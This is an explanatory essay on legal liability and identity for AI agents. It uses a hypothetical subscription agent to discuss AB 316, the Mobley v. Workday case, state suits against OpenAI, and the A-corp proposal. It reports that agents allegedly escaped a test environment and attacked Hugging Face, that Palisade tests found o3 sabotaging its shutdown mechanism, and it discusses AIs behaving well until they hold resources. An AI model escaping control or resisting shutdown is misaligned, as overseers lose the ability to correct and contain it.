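Waymo is both developer and deployer, whereas three companies share those roles here. Each retailer also writes its own instructions for the agent, so copies of the same model can behave differently. If the 500 violations were spread evenly across all the retailers, that would suggest a fault in the model, which the developer would have to fix. But they might all come from one large retailer whose instruction to keep sign-ups short triggered the fault in one in 200 of its 100,000 daily conversations. In that case, the retailer would have to change the instruction.

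If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can correct every copy centrally, perhaps faster than the 12 days Waymo needed for its school bus fix. But some business customers stay on older versions because an update can disrupt their systems.

A model is much harder to correct once its weights have been published. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anybody use it. People can also alter the model. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a case in which people removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had released publicly.

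### California's ban on blaming the machine

If a customer sued over the $15 in California, the companies could no longer argue in their defence that the agent had acted on its own. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316, which bars that defence, in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

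The law, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers all three companies in the example. None of them may argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The definition of AI includes systems that influence physical environments, so it is broad enough to cover driverless cars.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the claimant still needs a valid claim. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The retailer could blame the developer's model, and the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a rare failure. The University of San Diego (2025), a sponsor of the bill, said in a letter of support that even opponents agreed this should be the law. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

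The narrowness seems right, since a company that truly couldn't have foreseen the first missing notice can still say so.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: one tool and many employers

Job applicants have tried to sue together over one piece of software that many companies use. Derek Mobley says that from 2018 he applied for 80 to 100 jobs at various employers. He blames his rejections partly on Workday, which sells software for screening applicants. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

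Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argued that it was the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). A software supplier may therefore have to defend decisions that its customers say they made.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval to an opt-in collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. She treated the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants as one unified policy (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday objected that the group could include millions of people, but Judge Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's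 AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). In a later ruling the court kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

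Workday mainly argues that there is no single tool. The applicants challenge three features. Workday says two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. If that is right, many of them have no shared violation to complain about. The retailers' instructions would raise the same problem in the subscription example.

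Workday also argues that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker because most job applications end that way with or without AI. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers, but the data the two sides exchanged before trial don't include ages.

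### The states' suits against OpenAI

A state attorney general doesn't have to find thousands of willing claimants. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They filed separately in their own state courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

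The states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide. Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, and that some want limits on developing self-improving models. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

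Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI has tried to keep that case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. At the start of December, no ruling on the merits of the October suits had been reported.

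These suits rely on consumer-protection law, which lets a state treat many separate conversations as evidence of how one company behaved. That avoids some of the dispute in *Mobley* over whether every member of a group had the same experience. But the central claim is about what OpenAI said, so a company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue successfully, even if its chatbot behaved just as badly.

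A California suit filed in mid-November is closer to the problem of many copies. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

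The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI, and AB 316 rests on the same reasoning. The allegations are untested, but if the alleged timing is accurate, even a company with full access to its own systems can be slower than an outsider to notice what its agents are doing. The 500 customers in the subscription example have nothing as obvious to report as the attack Hugging Face could see on its own computers.

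### Thin and thick identity

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, think the law needs a way to identify which AI did something before anyone can be held responsible. They imagine a person in 2030 who lets an assistant, Claude, speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

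Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part, thin identity, means tying an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. This is hard because everyone who builds or uses agents has a reason to obscure the link in case something goes wrong.

Thick identity means telling the agents themselves apart, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. The authors think this is necessary because people can't foresee or supervise everything a capable agent does. They point out that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, nobody would think it enough to hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew the plan and could have stopped without sacrificing anything.

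This requires agents that respond to penalties. The claim is only that agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, so an agent that would lose money or computing power by breaking the law has a reason to choose another way to reach its goal. It is not a claim that an AI feels fear or wants anything in the human sense.

The employee comparison works less well for software. A developer can retrain a model or withdraw it, while Walmart can't change an employee's character overnight. The subscription agent leaves out the notice through a rare mistake, not as part of a plan, and the threat of a penalty is unlikely to prevent a mistake that the agent doesn't recognise. The case for thick identity is stronger when an agent works for months with its own budget and could gain by breaking a rule.

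### The A-corp

One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record.

An A-corp would act through cryptographic keys. When its owner sets it up, a managing AI gets a master key and can issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to look at network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permission back to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owners.

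Anything an agent did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act. An ordinary company can sometimes object that an employee acted far outside the job, but an A-corp could not make that objection about its agents.

This covers thin identity, while thick identity is meant to come from financial pressure. Agents need money for the computing power they run on, so those in charge of an A-corp should guard its funds and share control only with agents that have the same goals. An A-corp whose managers chose badly would waste its money or lose it in lawsuits, and eventually shut down. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and courts would never have to work out how many AIs were inside.

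On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government made a similar proposal, sending its congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, welcomes the idea but says the bill lacks a registry, keys and disclosure of owners, so a victim might not find the right company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to economic and political systems. The post replies that agents are entering those systems anyway and that registered ones would be easier to control.

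Arbel and colleagues answer the related worry that A-corps would let AIs take over much of the economy. They say that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money, keep AI out of critical sectors and let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. This assumes that voters keep their political power as economic power shifts away from them, which worried readers are likely to doubt.

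Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to do serious harm. The paper argues that an A-corp's wealth would at least be visible and open to confiscation, that a lawful way to gain resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from. These are reasons to expect fewer such cases, but they don't help much with a single disaster, because confiscation comes after the harm.

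Limited liability is a more ordinary problem, since an A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had put in. A retailer could give its sales agent an A-corp with $1,000 in the bank, and customers with larger claims would have to persuade a court to make the owners pay. Courts can already do this when owners put too little money into a company or use it to hide fraud, and under the A-corp proposal they should do it readily for A-corps.

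The incentive also depends on the AI having some use for the money. The paper concedes that an owner might take all of it as dividends. It suggests that owners may choose to pay their AIs by letting them spend some of it on their own goals, but few retailers would agree to that for a chatbot.

They expect voluntary registration to fall short, because a pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven car hits them, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp, and would penalise businesses that failed to check.

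### Whether identical copies are one offender

Arbel and colleagues use twins to explain how to count AI agents. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her savings so that nobody can seize them. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both as if they were one person.

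On this view, the number of offenders depends on the copies' goals. Two copies of the same model can have different goals. For example, if one user asks for a flight to Istanbul and another asks for one to Copenhagen, the copies may compete over the same budget. Copies that all work towards one result look more like a single agent.

There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early runs. When the instructions added that the computer held the only copy of the model, resistance increased in the models that already resisted shutdown. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But a model trained on human writing may have learned this behavior from stories in which machines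 fight to survive, so the tests are weak evidence for deciding whom to punish.

The goals test can't determine how many offenders there are in the case of the subscription agent. Each instance might be trying to complete its own sale, which would make 500 offenders a day, or all of them might be trying to sell subscriptions for the same software, which would make one. They would behave the same way in both cases. Each instance also ends with its conversation, so it no longer exists to be punished by the time anybody complains.

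Asking whether a single correction would fix all the copies is more practical than counting offenders. Copies with the same weights and instructions almost certainly share the fault, so a regulator should treat them as one source of violations. Copies with different instructions may need separate fixes. The number of offenders doesn't affect compensation, because each customer lost $15 whether one agent or 500 took it.

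A-corps could make this pattern harder to see. If each of the 10,000 retailers had its own A-corp, each A-corp would average one violation every 20 days, and the registry would show thousands of occasional offenders and no serious one. If the software company instead ran every copy of the same software through a single A-corp, the registry would show one offender with 500 violations a day. The registry Arbel and colleagues describe stores owners, keys and permissions, and it would also need to record the model version.

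### Law-following agents, identifiers and human duties

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be designed to rigorously obey a broad set of laws and refuse a user's order to break them. O'Keefe and his colleagues would place legal duties directly on agents. They think current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers don't need to translate laws into code, the approach earlier writers imagined.

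This is most useful when a user gives an illegal order. If a retailer told the agent to hide the price, the agent would refuse. It does less to prevent accidental violations, since the subscription agent already follows the rule 99,999 times in 100,000. Training that made it ten times more reliable would still leave 50 violations a day. An error in how the model interprets a law might also appear in every copy.

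Arbel and colleagues' A-corp, by contrast, is meant to make agents comply even if they don't care about the law, by changing what happens to them after they act. It is compatible with O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to change what agents are willing to do.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest a more modest step, which is to attach an identifier to each instance, such as a single chat session, with information that others could look up. An investigator could then find out whom to contact about an incident. Arbel and colleagues think such schemes could solve the thin identity problem but not the thick one. A regulator dealing with the subscription agent mostly needs thin identity.

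Identifiers create a privacy risk because companies could use them to track what a person's agent does in different places. For A-corps, Arbel and colleagues adopt a solution modeled on credit cards. A shop checks that the card is valid, but only the bank knows whose it is, unless a legal process requires the bank to disclose it. People who run published weights could still remove or forge an identifier, so the scheme would work only if banks and other businesses refused to deal with agents that lacked a valid one.

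Other scholars think duties should stay with people and companies. Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI cause injuries. The reasonable-care standard he later proposed with Ian Ayres follows the same approach. Lynn LoPucki goes further and argues for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mostly for crime.

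For agents like the one selling subscriptions, Balkin's position is more convincing than the alternative. A company has to carry out every useful response, from changing the instructions to refunding the money. Giving the agent duties of its own would add a defendant that has no assets unless somebody supplies them. Balkin's position is weaker when no company is within legal reach, for example if an anonymous user abroad starts an agent on published weights and lets it run. An A-corp requirement might help there by cutting unregistered agents off from banks and cloud services.

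### The four views and the subscription agent

Ticketing each violation would need the most adaptation. No officer watches the conversations, and a ticket would have to name one of three companies. The penalties could be large if a state could prove how many violations occurred. If one customer in 15 lived in Florida, about 33 of the daily violations would happen there. At Florida's maximum penalty of $10,000 each, they could cost $330,000 a day. But Florida reserves that penalty for companies that knew or should have known they were breaking the law, so the early violations might cost nothing.

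Knowledge of the violations may be split between companies, a problem prosecutors wouldn't face with a company like Waymo. The retailers receive the complaints, while the developer may hold the logs. In *Bank of New England*, the jury could combine what different employees knew, but they all worked for one bank. Even a court that accepted Diamantis's idea of an extended corporate mind would have to decide which company's mind included the agent. If the developer found the fault and concealed it, prosecutors might need only ordinary fraud law.

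Correcting the defect suits the technology best, at least for a hosted model, but most of the laws and procedures needed to require it do not exist. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model will escape human control, which is a very different problem from a missing subscription notice. The closest substitute for a recall is a court order in a consumer-protection case, such as the one the eight states are seeking to require changes to ChatGPT. A state could obtain such an order without a new agency, but only after noticing the problem and suing, and no order could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

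Compensation carries over with the least change. Customers can already sue sellers under contract and consumer law, AB 316 removes one defence in California, and *Mobley* shows that a software supplier may be liable alongside the businesses that use its product. A $15 loss is too small to sue over individually, so customers would need a class action. The seller's terms might require private arbitration instead, but a court may not enforce that requirement. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a dispute over automatic renewals of xAI's SuperGrok subscription to arbitration because the notice of the terms was not conspicuous enough.

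None of this helps until someone links the cases to the same model. A legislature could start by requiring every receipt to show the agent's identifier and model version, and by having the states pool their complaints. If each state received three complaints a month, mostly about different retailers, the pool would contain about 150 a month about the same model.
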